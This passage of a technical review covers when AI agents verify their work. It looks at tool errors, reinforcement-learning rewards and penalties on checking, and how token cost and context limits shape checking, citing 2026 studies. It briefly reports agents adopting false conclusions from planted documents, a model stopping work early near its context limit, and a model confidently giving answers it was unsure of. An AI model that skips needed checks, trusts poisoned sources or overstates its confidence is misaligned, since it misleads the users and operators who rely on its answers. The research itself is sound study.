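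Required reflection restored accuracy to 100%, while optional checking left it at around 80%. The models called the optional verifiers in 26 of 109 runs, though they often checked in some other way, such as repeating a calculation. When checking was optional, they were right in 76 of the 78 runs where they checked in any way, compared with 12 of the 31 where they didn't. Models may be more likely to check when an error is easy to spot, so the benefit of checking could be smaller than this gap.

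Reflection also did little harm when the tools worked properly. Each model wrongly distrusted one correct tool result in 31 runs, and neither lost any accuracy. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, asking "Are you sure?" led models to abandon right answers. Here, the model could find evidence of an error by recalculating the result and comparing the two values.

The perfect scores call for some caution. With 28 right answers out of 28, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 87.7%. The tool gave a false result only once per run, so in 11 of the 55 reflection runs the model got the true value by repeating its request. A tool with a lasting fault would have repeated the wrong value. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools, whereas the lighthouse agent can't calculate how many keepers there were in 1950.

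A tool can also mislead a checker by describing a correct result badly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When 4,772 documents matched a search for the year 1920, one tool returned the first 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Three models judged false answers based on this and two other kinds of misleading output, and accepted them in all 90 judgments. When Jeffries reworded the output to state each result's limits, the models rejected the same answers in all 90. Clearer labels barely helped with a fourth problem, in which agents confused two kinds of identification number. The cases came from known faults in one system, so they don't show how common such faults are.

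### Content or amount

Small changes in content can have large effects even when the amount of text hardly changes. Jeffries's clearer wording made the tool output slightly longer, yet it corrected the verdicts. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four models passages containing the answer to a question. In some runs, the conversation also included a single sentence with the model's own earlier wrong answer. That sentence lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points and each of the other three models' accuracy by no more than two points. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) likewise attributes most of the loss in long-context retrieval to competing statements.

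Pagadala and colleagues also increased the number of results per search from five to 20. Two agents then found a larger share of the pages containing the answer, by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 6. Putting a decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy much more, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage.

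Extra searching can do harm even when the agent already has the information it needs. When Nemotron was given the decisive passages but no search tools, it answered correctly in 93 of 104 attempts. When it had both the passages and search tools, Pagadala and colleagues counted only 21 correct answers in 52 runs. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but many of the failures came from the searching itself. In 19 of the 51 runs that finished without a technical fault, the agent searched until it reached its limit and then gave no answer.

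In other systems, more searching was mostly wasteful. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tested a fact-checker running on a small model. In a small collection of relevant sources, one search found complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Methods that searched further used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. An agent that chose its own searches corrected 10 wrong verdicts and made 18 right ones wrong, though some of these changes were probably random, because the model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. The fact-checker wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, but it had complete evidence for 33 of them, so more searching could not have fixed those errors.

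Comparing successful and failed runs can make searching look more harmful than it is. On questions where some agents succeeded and others failed, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that the successful agents made 14 fewer searches on average but found much more of the necessary evidence. The paper treats the extra searches as a symptom of failure, since an agent that can't find the answer keeps looking.

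The resources used and the risk of running out of steps depend mainly on how much the agent searches, while false conclusions and answers given where it would otherwise have abstained depend mainly on what it finds. Overconfidence is harder to attribute to one or the other, because the type of feedback seems to matter, but a survey quoted in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also links overconfidence to a growing context.

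Each extra search is another chance to retrieve something false. Suppose each search independently has a 2% chance of returning a persuasive false page. An agent then has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one such page in three searches, and about a 45% chance in 30. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of the runs in which they retrieved an invented document. Later searches may also turn up evidence against a false page, but only if the agent looks for it.

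## Whether training rewards or penalizes checking

An agent may search too much or too little because of how its developers trained it. Many agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer and sometimes also on the length of the run. Training therefore makes checking more common only if checking corrects enough answers to outweigh any penalty for the added length.

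### How a reward affects checking

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times. The software then gives each attempt an advantage, based on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With an outcome reward, r depends only on the final answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Suppose the lighthouse agent makes eight attempts and gets six right. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes every check in the six right attempts more likely, including any that changed nothing. If all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns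 nothing from that task.

Developers often add a penalty for tokens or tool calls to the reward. Suppose checking raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 and uses 10,000 more tokens. With a penalty of λ per 1,000 tokens, and ignoring the tokens used with or without checking, the average reward is 0.80 without checking and 0.84 − 10λ with it. Checking gives a higher reward only if λ is below 0.004. Above that, training pushes the model to stop checking, even though this makes its answers less accurate.

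Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a general rule. Using a tool earns more reward if

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > (λ/R) × extra cost,

where R is the reward for a right answer. If λ is zero, a tool call that helps once in 10,000 attempts is worth making, however much text it returns. At λ = 0.004 and R = 1, the lighthouse agent's 4,500-token check of the date would have to raise accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and its 27,000-token check of the cause by 10.8. These figures assume that the penalty counts tool output. A penalty on only the text the model writes would charge much less for a look-up.

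Training rewards an agent for correcting an error only if the grader can detect that error. If the grader scores only the date, checking the number and the cause brings no reward, and any length penalty means those checks lower the total. If the grader measures half of the improvement in the earlier example, the gain counts as 0.02 instead of 0.04, and the length penalty above which checking lowers the reward falls to 0.002. Training also won't discourage an agent from dropping citations during a revision if the grader doesn't score citations.

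Even a small penalty for checking can have a large effect on easy tasks. Suppose all eight attempts are right, and four of them include a check that lowers the reward by 0.02. The rewards are then 0.98 and 1.00. Standard GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the penalty were 0.5. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, which would give −0.01 and +0.01. With the division, the penalty has the most effect on tasks the model always gets right. Checks are least useful on those tasks, but a model that stops checking on them may also check less on hard ones.

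### When outcome reward increases tool use

Zeng and colleagues used an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The researchers estimated the most calls that could be useful by finding the largest number the models had needed for a right answer to each problem before this training, then averaging across problems. The trained models consistently exceeded that estimate.

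But the estimate comes from models that could solve fewer problems, and the newly solved ones may need more tool calls. In the final tests, the 7B model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and made 4.5 calls per problem, compared with 10.4% and 1.4 calls for the original model. The paper also doesn't separate checks from calculations the answer required, so it shows that outcome reward can increase tool use a lot, but not how much of the increase was redundant checking.

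The paper also reports that most models did worse on easy school math problems when they had the tool, which the researchers attribute to unnecessary context. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while making only about one call per ten attempts, so more than four in ten of those calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one to account for the loss. The researchers also classed problems as easy if the model usually solved them without the tool, which probably inflated the no-tool scores.

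### When outcome reward reduces tool use

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, saw the opposite effect. They trained Mini-o3, a small model that can zoom in on parts of an image, to answer questions about how objects are arranged in space. With an outcome reward, the share of attempts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. A preference for short runs can't easily explain the whole decline, because the researchers excluded attempts that ran over the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, and used a version of the training method meant to reduce its bias toward short answers.

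They then tried other ways of training the same model:

| Training | Accuracy | Attempts using the tool by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 59.2% | about 2% |
| Outcome reward, tool banned | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for right answers that used the tool | 59.9% | 100% |
| Extra term encouraging varied output | 62.9% | about 3% |
| Extra term encouraging varied output, tool banned | 57.8% | 0% |

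The bonus made the model use the tool in every attempt but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The model made about three times as many crops per question, but they overlapped as much as before. On a related test of depth perception, training with the bonus lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.5%. A similar bonus for checking could produce many repetitive checks.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tool helps the model learn early in training, even though the model later stops using it. This would explain why banning the tool lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the drop.

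Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, provide evidence against a lasting benefit. They trained each of two models both with and without a similar zoom tool, then tested every version without it. Training with the tool made almost no difference. The older model scored 63.6% after training with it and 64.4% after training without it, and the newer one scored 68.1% and 67.8%.

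Their main experiment separates the answers a tool fixes from those it breaks. They tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points during training. The difference in accuracy follows the earlier formula for checking, with the tool's fix and break rates as g and h. The researchers split both the fixes and the breaks by whether the model called the tool. Answers can change even without a call, because the tool's description in the instructions can affect the model.

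Training with an outcome reward mostly reduced the harm from tool calls. The calls spoiled fewer answers that the models could get right without the tool, and the older model also became less sensitive to the tool's description. But the models barely improved at using the tool to solve problems they still couldn't solve without it. By the paper's measure, changes in the tool's effect accounted for only 30% of the older model's total change in performance and 22% of the newer one's. The rest was improvement that also appeared without the tool.

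Less tool use didn't always mean better judgment about when the tool was needed. On three of the benchmarks, the older model failed 370 problems both before and after training, even with the tool available. It didn't call the tool in 271 of them. The researchers examined 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. If that sample is representative, missed calls account for about 220 of the 370 failures, even though the reward did not penalize calls. In the other 99 failures, the model called the tool. It zoomed in on the wrong place in 52 of these, and in another 37 it had the right part of the image but still answered wrongly.

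The different trends may reflect how useful the tools were. Python can do calculations that a small model often gets wrong, whereas zooming in may do little to help answer a question about a whole scene. If calls aren't penalized, outcome reward should increase those that make right answers more likely and reduce those that make them less likely. It has no direct effect on calls that make no difference, so these can become more or less common as the other calls do.

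These calls gather evidence or do calculations, so they are only partly comparable to checks of a finished draft. The context available during training can also affect how many calls an agent makes. Nong and colleagues' search agent, for example, made more calls when it trained with only its latest tool results in context.

### Penalties for extra calls

Zeng and colleagues also tried a reward that discourages tool use. A right answer earned 1, minus 0.05 for each tool call, and a wrong answer earned −1. They started from models that had already learned to use the tool during training with an outcome reward. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tool calls per problem in parentheses.

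| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with call penalty | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, with call penalty | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The penalty cut the 7B model's calls by two-thirds on average and made little difference to accuracy on two of the three tests. On the third, AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or ten fewer right answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems. The drop could be chance, or some of the lost calls could have been useful.

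Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, applied a similar idea to web-style questions. Their software records n, the fewest searches the model has ever needed to answer a particular question correctly. When a later attempt uses m searches and gets the answer right, the search part of its reward is

e^(−0.75 × max(0, m − n)).

Half of the total reward is for using few searches, and the other half is for accuracy. A wrong answer gets neither half, so the model can't gain by giving up early. But one lucky guess without searching sets n to zero, and every later attempt that looks up the answer receives a penalty.

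The full system made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier system trained with an outcome reward, with comparable accuracy. But the full system also used written advice drawn from earlier attempts, so the penalty wasn't the only difference. With only the penalty removed, searches on HotpotQA rose from 1.62 to 2.06 per question, and the share of answers that a model judged right rose from 64.2% to 65.3%. The rise in accuracy could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the penalty had removed some useful searches.

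### Penalties for reflection

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalize rechecking within the model's own reasoning. Their method, ARLCP, counts words and phrases that often begin a recheck, such as "wait" and "hmm". The reward is

r = C × (1 − α₁f(reflection) − α₂f(length)),

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function f compares an attempt with the right attempts at the same problem and gives a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average attempt. The weights α₁ and α₂ always add up to 0.2. The reflection weight α₁ is 0.05 for attempts with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for those with 41 to 80, and 0.15 for those with more.

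A right answer therefore receives a reward between 0.8 and 1, however much the model reflects. If a recheck turns a wrong answer into a right one, the reward rises from 0 to at least 0.8. Reflecting lowers the reward only when the model would have been right without it.

The paper describes this as allowing more reflection on complex problems, but the formula weights reflection most heavily where the model reflects most, which tends to be on hard problems. Counting words is also a crude way to measure checking, because "wait" can introduce an important correction, and a model could learn to recheck without using any of the listed words.

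The researchers trained two small reasoning models on about 40,000 math problems. On five math tests, the 1.5B model's answers became 53.1% shorter and its accuracy rose 5.8 points on average. The 7B model's answers became 35.0% shorter and its accuracy rose 2.7 points. These gains suggest that the models were reflecting too much, but practice on the math problems could have raised accuracy by itself. The main comparisons don't include the same training with an outcome reward alone, which would test this.

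Part of the gain on hard problems may come from fewer answers being cut off at the token limit. The test allowed 16,000 tokens, and the smaller model had been using more than 12,000 on average for AIME problems, so some of its attempts probably reached the limit. But its largest gain, 8.9 points, came on GSM8K, where its answers had averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

The reflection penalty alone raised the smaller model's accuracy by 5.6 points and shortened its answers by 29.6%, while a length penalty alone raised accuracy by only 1.4 points and shortened answers by 58.1%. This suggests that penalizing reflection is safer than penalizing all text, though the length penalty also removed more text.

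Results on the hardest problems were less consistent. The AIME 2024 score of an 8B model based on Llama fell from 48.5% to 44.6%, even though the model's average across the five tests rose by 2.0 points.

### A reward for necessary calls

Outcome reward can also teach a model to use a tool for an irrelevant reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems, adding a meaningless label that resembled a web-index entry to the factual questions. The model learned to associate the label with searching. On GSM8K problems, which don't require searching, its search rate was 0.9% without the label and 40.1% with it.

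To prevent this, a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a right answer. Unnecessary searches on math problems almost disappeared, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

But the judge's instructions count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and they list "double-checking" among the unnecessary uses. If the lighthouse agent searched again to confirm a figure it had already found, it could lose half a point even if the second search caught an error. The judge is also given only the question, the tool and the text sent to the tool, so it can't tell whether the agent had a good reason to doubt its draft.

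The published results for this reward cover only math problems, where the researchers were trying to eliminate searching. The results don't show whether the model also stopped making useful second searches on factual questions. Each result comes from a single training run.

### How much a check must help

With the formulas, one can calculate how much a check must raise accuracy to earn more reward than not checking. The calculations below assume that wrong answers earn no accuracy credit in LightSearcher. For ARLCP, they assume that checking raises both the reflection and the length of an attempt from one standard deviation below average to one above.

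| Reward | Cost of the check | Gain needed if 30% of drafts are right | Gain needed if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | None | Any gain | Any gain |
| Penalty of 0.004 per 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Zeng and colleagues' call penalty | First call | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| ARLCP | More reflection and length | 3.2 points | 8.7 points |
| LightSearcher | One search above the minimum | 10.8 points | Impossible |
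| Yang and colleagues' necessity reward | One call judged unnecessary | 50 points | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even a check that corrected every error would earn less than no check. If accuracy is 80% without checking, a perfect check adds 20 points, but it would have to add 29 under LightSearcher, or 50 under the necessity reward, to earn as much as no check. Training with either reward can therefore remove useful checks as well as useless ones.

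Zeng and colleagues' penalty and those in ARLCP and LightSearcher apply only to right answers, so when drafts are usually wrong, checking needs a smaller gain in accuracy to be rewarded. This is appropriate because checking has more errors to correct in those cases. But the papers report accuracy and the number of calls or reflection words, not how many of the removed checks had been correcting errors. If training also improved the model in other ways, average accuracy could stay stable even though useful checks were lost.

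### DeepSeek's length constraint

*DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the length constraint in the model's training limited its performance. DeepSeek also built a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty.

| Test | Standard model | Output tokens | Speciale | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5% | 19,000 | 99.2% | 27,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% | 16,000 | 96.0% | 23,000 |
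| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 7,000 | 85.7% | 16,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% | 16,000 | 88.7% | 27,000 |

If the extra tokens caused the entire gain, they would be worth using on HMMT at any penalty below about 0.008 per 1,000 tokens. On the other three tests, the limit would be about 0.004 to 0.005. A penalty the size of the one in the earlier example might therefore realistically make a model stop doing useful reasoning.

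But the two models differ in more than the length penalty. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data, while it also trained the standard model on agent tasks and general conversation. Speciale's training also included data and a reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier project on mathematical proofs. Either difference could have improved Speciale's scores. The longer answers may also contain more attempts at a solution rather than more checks. None of these tests involves a long agent run. A controlled comparison would train the same model on the same data with different length penalties and count how often checks corrected an error.

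### Training a model to check its own solutions

Developers can also teach checking directly. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* found that command-line agents miss many of their own errors, and it describes a training method in which a stronger model demonstrates how to check. A small student model works on a task until it has a complete solution. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, then takes over with the same history and files. Its instructions are to test the solution, repair any fault and test again.

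The researchers kept only the runs that passed the official grader, and removed the teacher's special instructions. They then trained the student to imitate the teacher's part of each run, with its own earlier work as context. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate complete runs by the teacher, on the same tasks and with the same number of examples. These are the success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

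| Student | Before training | After imitating complete teacher runs | After imitating the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Learning from the teacher's checks and repairs raised success by 9.7 to 16.9 points, probably because the student practiced on its own kinds of mistakes. In a separate test, the 9B student succeeded 33.3% of the time after training on the teacher's checks of the student's own solutions, compared with 29.2% when the teacher had also written the solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, imitating complete runs lowered the 9B student's score from 62.0% to 36.1%, while learning from the checks and repairs lowered it only to 59.8%.

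Averaged over the three students, success rose by 12.7 points. Work after the first complete solution contributed 7.2 points and better first solutions contributed the other 5.5, so better checking was not the only cause of the gain. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may improve earlier decisions. The teacher's repairs may also have taught the students general programming skills.

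On tasks that all versions of a student could solve, the students took 12% to 36% fewer turns after training and made slightly fewer tool calls. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text of their own, but they reread the growing history less often because they took fewer turns. Their total token use stayed about the same or fell.

This method has some of the same flaws as an outcome reward. The researchers kept only runs whose final solution passed, so the training examples can include checks that contributed nothing to the success. This selection also excludes any run in which the teacher corrected a real fault but the solution failed for another reason.

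## Whether cost and context limits discourage checking in use

Besides training, cost can influence how much an agent checks. The people and companies that operate agents pay for every token, so they have a reason to ask for fewer checks. But cost makes answers worse only if checking is expensive, operators cut it for that reason, and the checks they cut had been correcting errors. There is good evidence that checking can be expensive, less that operators cut it, and very little that answers get worse as a result.

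### What a check costs over a whole run

The model rereads its context at every step, so a check adds more input tokens than the returned text contains. If an agent fetches a 5,000-token page at step 10 of a 50-step run, the model reads that page at each of the 40 remaining steps, adding 200,000 input tokens. The same page fetched at step 45 would add only 25,000. In general, a page of p tokens fetched at step k of an n-step run adds p(n − k) input tokens.

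Caching makes this rereading much cheaper. The provider stores a processed copy of the beginning of the context and charges less when the model reuses it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The table applies those prices to the 5,000-token page, assuming the model reads it once at full price and from the cache after that.

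| When the agent fetches the page | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 of 50 | 200,000 | $1.60 | $0.08 |
| Step 45 of 50 | 25,000 | $0.20 | $0.04 |

With caching, reading the page 40 times costs about twice as much as reading it once. Writing text to the cache can cost extra. For GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input rate. The small charges for cache reads also add up, because they apply to the whole context at every step. When it announced Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic described cache reads as a large share of the cost of long-running agent work.

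Checks made early in a run can be the most useful, but without caching they are also the most expensive. Caching cuts the extra cost of fetching the page early from $1.40 to about $0.04.

But caching doesn't free any room in the context. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, and a cached page uses as much of that limit as an uncached one. If a checking record distracts the model, caching the record doesn't make it less distracting.

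Caching can even discourage operators from clearing old records, because cached text can be reused only if everything before it stays the same. If the agent deletes the 5,000-token page when 35,000 tokens follow it, the provider must process those 35,000 tokens again at full price, which costs about 27 cents more than reading them from the cache. Deleting the page saves a tenth of a cent per step, so the run would need about 270 more steps to recover the cost.

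Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-GC*, describe a system that makes this calculation before it clears anything. They estimate the benefit as

N(C − C′) − cost of breaking the cache − cost of planning the deletion,

where N is the number of times the model is expected to reuse the context, and C and C′ are the average input costs before and after clearing. The system waits if the benefit is too small. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, it reduced average daytime input by 10% to 15%. The company divided accounts by the first letter of their email addresses, not at random, and it measured tokens rather than money or the quality of answers.

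Clearing can remove some of the agent's own reasoning as well as evidence it needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that its interface drops the model's stored reasoning if the operator's software edits earlier parts of the conversation. OpenAI warns that answers can then get worse and the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work.

### What the extra tokens buy

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared the costs and benefits of several ways to improve an agent's answers. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions from HotPotQA and GSM8K, and checked claims from FEVER against Wikipedia. Simhadri ran each method three times, on 500 items from HotPotQA and FEVER and 1,015 from GSM8K.

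In the critique-and-retry method, the model criticizes a failed attempt, writes a new plan and starts again, up to seven attempts in all. In one-pass revision, it rereads the record of a single attempt and may rewrite the answer, but can't use any more tools. The other two methods make three independent attempts, then either take a vote or have the model combine them. The table shows each method's gain in accuracy over a single attempt, in percentage points, with its relative token use in parentheses.

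| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and retry | +7.7 (5.08×) | +16.2 (5.34×) | +9.0 (1.53×) |
| One-pass revision | +0.9 (1.35×) | +1.5 (1.71×) | +10.2 (1.28×) |
| Vote among three attempts | +6.1 (3.04×) | +1.1 (3.07×) | +3.5 (3.07×) |
| Three attempts combined by the model | +4.4 (3.86×) | +4.5 (4.29×) | +12.0 (3.75×) |

The results for critique and retry are too favorable because the software stopped as soon as an answer matched the known right one, and a deployed agent has no known answer to check against. The break rate was therefore zero, as in the early experiments that Huang and colleagues criticized, and the model used no tokens reconsidering right answers. Simhadri acknowledges that accuracy would be lower and cost higher in practice. On HotPotQA, a single attempt was right 38.3% of the time. If the agent had to rely on its own verdicts, changing one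 in five of those right answers to wrong ones would cancel the 7.7-point gain.

Voting doesn't need the known answer, and on HotPotQA it achieved most of the same gain with about 40% fewer tokens. The paper describes the three-attempt methods as more expensive than critique and retry on this benchmark, but its figures show that they are less expensive.

One-pass revision worked well only on the math problems in GSM8K. The gain on HotPotQA was smaller than the variation between runs. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading its work, but rereading its searches won't supply a fact they missed. The large gain on GSM8K may also depend on the setup, because Simhadri turned off the model's extended reasoning. A model that reasons at length before answering would probably leave fewer mistakes for revision to fix.

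Because of these differences, the number of extra tokens used for each additional right answer varies widely. Critique and retry used about 490,000 on HotPotQA, while one-pass revision used about 10,000 on GSM8K.

Much of the token use from retries went to questions the agent never solved. In one run on HotPotQA, the fifth of the questions that used the most tokens accounted for more than half of all tokens but only 12 of the 221 right answers. The agent retried until it got the answer right or ran out of attempts, so the questions that used the most tokens were bound to include most of the failures. An operator could still save money by allowing fewer attempts, but would lose a few right answers.

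### What developers advise

Records of how operators configure their agents would be the best evidence that cost leads them to reduce checking. Developers' published advice is less direct evidence, because it's unclear how many operators follow it.

The clearest advice to check less is in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, an undated guide to a model released in July 2026. Anthropic recommends removing instructions such as "include a final verification step", because the model already checks its work without being told to. According to the guide, this saves tokens "with no loss in quality". Anthropic also suggests telling the model not to double-check its work with subagents, which are extra agents it starts for parts of a task.

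The guide gives no measurements for its claim about quality. The instructions may be redundant, since the command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied also checked their work unprompted. But those checks were too lenient, so a model that checks by default may still need a better check. In testing Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Such confidence makes it harder for an operator to know which answers need another check.

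OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives similar but more limited advice. The guide is undated, and its main model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026. OpenAI notes that the model may test small coding changes more broadly than necessary. It suggests telling the model to complete the required checks, then repeat or extend them only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2, which came out in November 2026, suggests telling the model to skip new tests unless the user asks for them, the project requires them, or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss. But it also recommends asking the model to verify that it has completed all the requested work. The advice on tests fits the earlier experiments on software repair, in which asking for more or fewer tests usually changed token use much more than the success rate.

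Anthropic's undated documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, goes further and explains how to make checks compulsory by running a test automatically and preventing the agent from finishing until the test passes. After eight consecutive failures, the software lets the agent stop anyway. The documentation also suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, which conflicts with the suggested instruction for Opus 5 not to use subagents for verification.

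Another reason for the newer advice, besides cost, is that an instruction that made an older model check its work may only make a newer one check twice. In an older, undated guide for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic encouraged developers to give agents verification tools and to let them use all their available context on long tasks.

Operators can also reduce checking indirectly by lowering a model's effort setting. This setting affects how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes, according to Hallie's July 2026 post on Anthropic's blog, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The default is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. OpenAI recommends starting new GPT-6.2 projects at medium.

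According to Anthropic's undated guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model at low effort is less likely to search than its predecessor, Fable 5, and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected requests, or telling the model to look up names it doesn't confidently recognize. This is good evidence that a setting operators use to save money can reduce look-ups. The guide doesn't report how many answers become wrong as a result.

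### How agents behave when they can see a limit

Agents might also check less if they are told that their resources are limited. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested the effect of showing agents their remaining budget. They gave search agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. In one version, the software added a note after each tool result showing how much of the budget the agent had used and how much remained.

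The note raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Without it, the agents often stopped with most of their allowance unused, because they thought they had found a good enough answer or were stuck. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

| Allowance for each tool | Note about the budget | Accuracy | Searches used | Page visits used | Cost per question |
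|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

When shown a limit of ten calls per tool, the agent searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages. But the note showing the limit also told the agent to make the best use of its resources, and the agent received advice at the start on how to use its budget. Either the limit or this encouragement could explain the increase.

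The accuracy differences are also uncertain. Raising the allowance from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question, but accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Such a small increase in searching probably didn't cause that rise, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of it.

One well-documented case shows the opposite behavior. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering article that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began finishing its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. The company calls this "context anxiety". Summarizing the history wasn't enough to prevent it, so the developers had to clear the context and start a new agent with notes on the work so far.

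Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* confirms this account and adds that the behavior was gone in Claude Opus 4.5, while the earlier article describes it as largely gone. Neither gives a rate or mentions whether the model skipped checks. Final checks come at the end of a run, so they are likely to be the first thing an agent skips when it finishes early. The suggested instructions for Fable 5.1 still tell the model that a long context is not a reason to stop.

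These findings are compatible. The agents in the experiment by Liu and colleagues usually had plenty of budget left, so the note mostly showed that they could continue. Sonnet 4.5 stopped early when it seemed to have little room left. An accurate display of the remaining budget could therefore encourage checking early in a run and discourage it near the end.

### Whether answers get worse

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of removing an agent's verification step. In their fuller system, BATS, the model compares each proposed answer with every condition in the question. It then decides, based partly on the remaining budget, whether to accept the answer, continue the same line of research or try another.

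Without the verification step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 18.7% to 15.4%, or about 42 fewer right answers out of 1,266. It also fell on two smaller benchmarks, but by only about four questions on one (39.1% to 37.7%) and two on the other (23.0% to 22.0%). Besides checking the answer, the step replaces the history with a summary when the agent continues, and it can send the agent back to search, so some of the benefit may come from a shorter context or extra attempts.

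In these tests, the system stopped at the first answer that passed verification. When it instead used its remaining budget to look for other answers and chose among them, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 18.7% to 24.6%. Stopping at the first accepted answer therefore reduced accuracy more than removing verification did.

The March article from Anthropic describes a developer who reduced checking partly to save money. The developer's system used one agent to plan a piece of software, a second to build it, and a third to test it by clicking through it as a user would. Given a one-sentence request for a program for making video games, this system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. The game was playable in the version this system built, whereas characters didn't respond to the controls in the single agent's version.

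The planning agent had also turned the request into a list of 16 features, so testing was not the only difference. To make the system cheaper and faster, the developer first simplified it drastically, but could not match the original results. The developer then removed one part at a time, using a newer model, Opus 4.6. The testing agent now checked the program after it was fully built instead of at every stage.

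Even then, it found faults that the builder had missed. In a music program, for example, the record button switched on and off but didn't record anything. The article concludes that a separate tester is worth its cost on tasks the model can't do reliably alone, but unnecessary on easier ones. This agrees with the break-even formula. But the developer didn't build the same program under both testing schedules, so the article doesn't measure what the less frequent testing missed.

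### When an error costs more than a check

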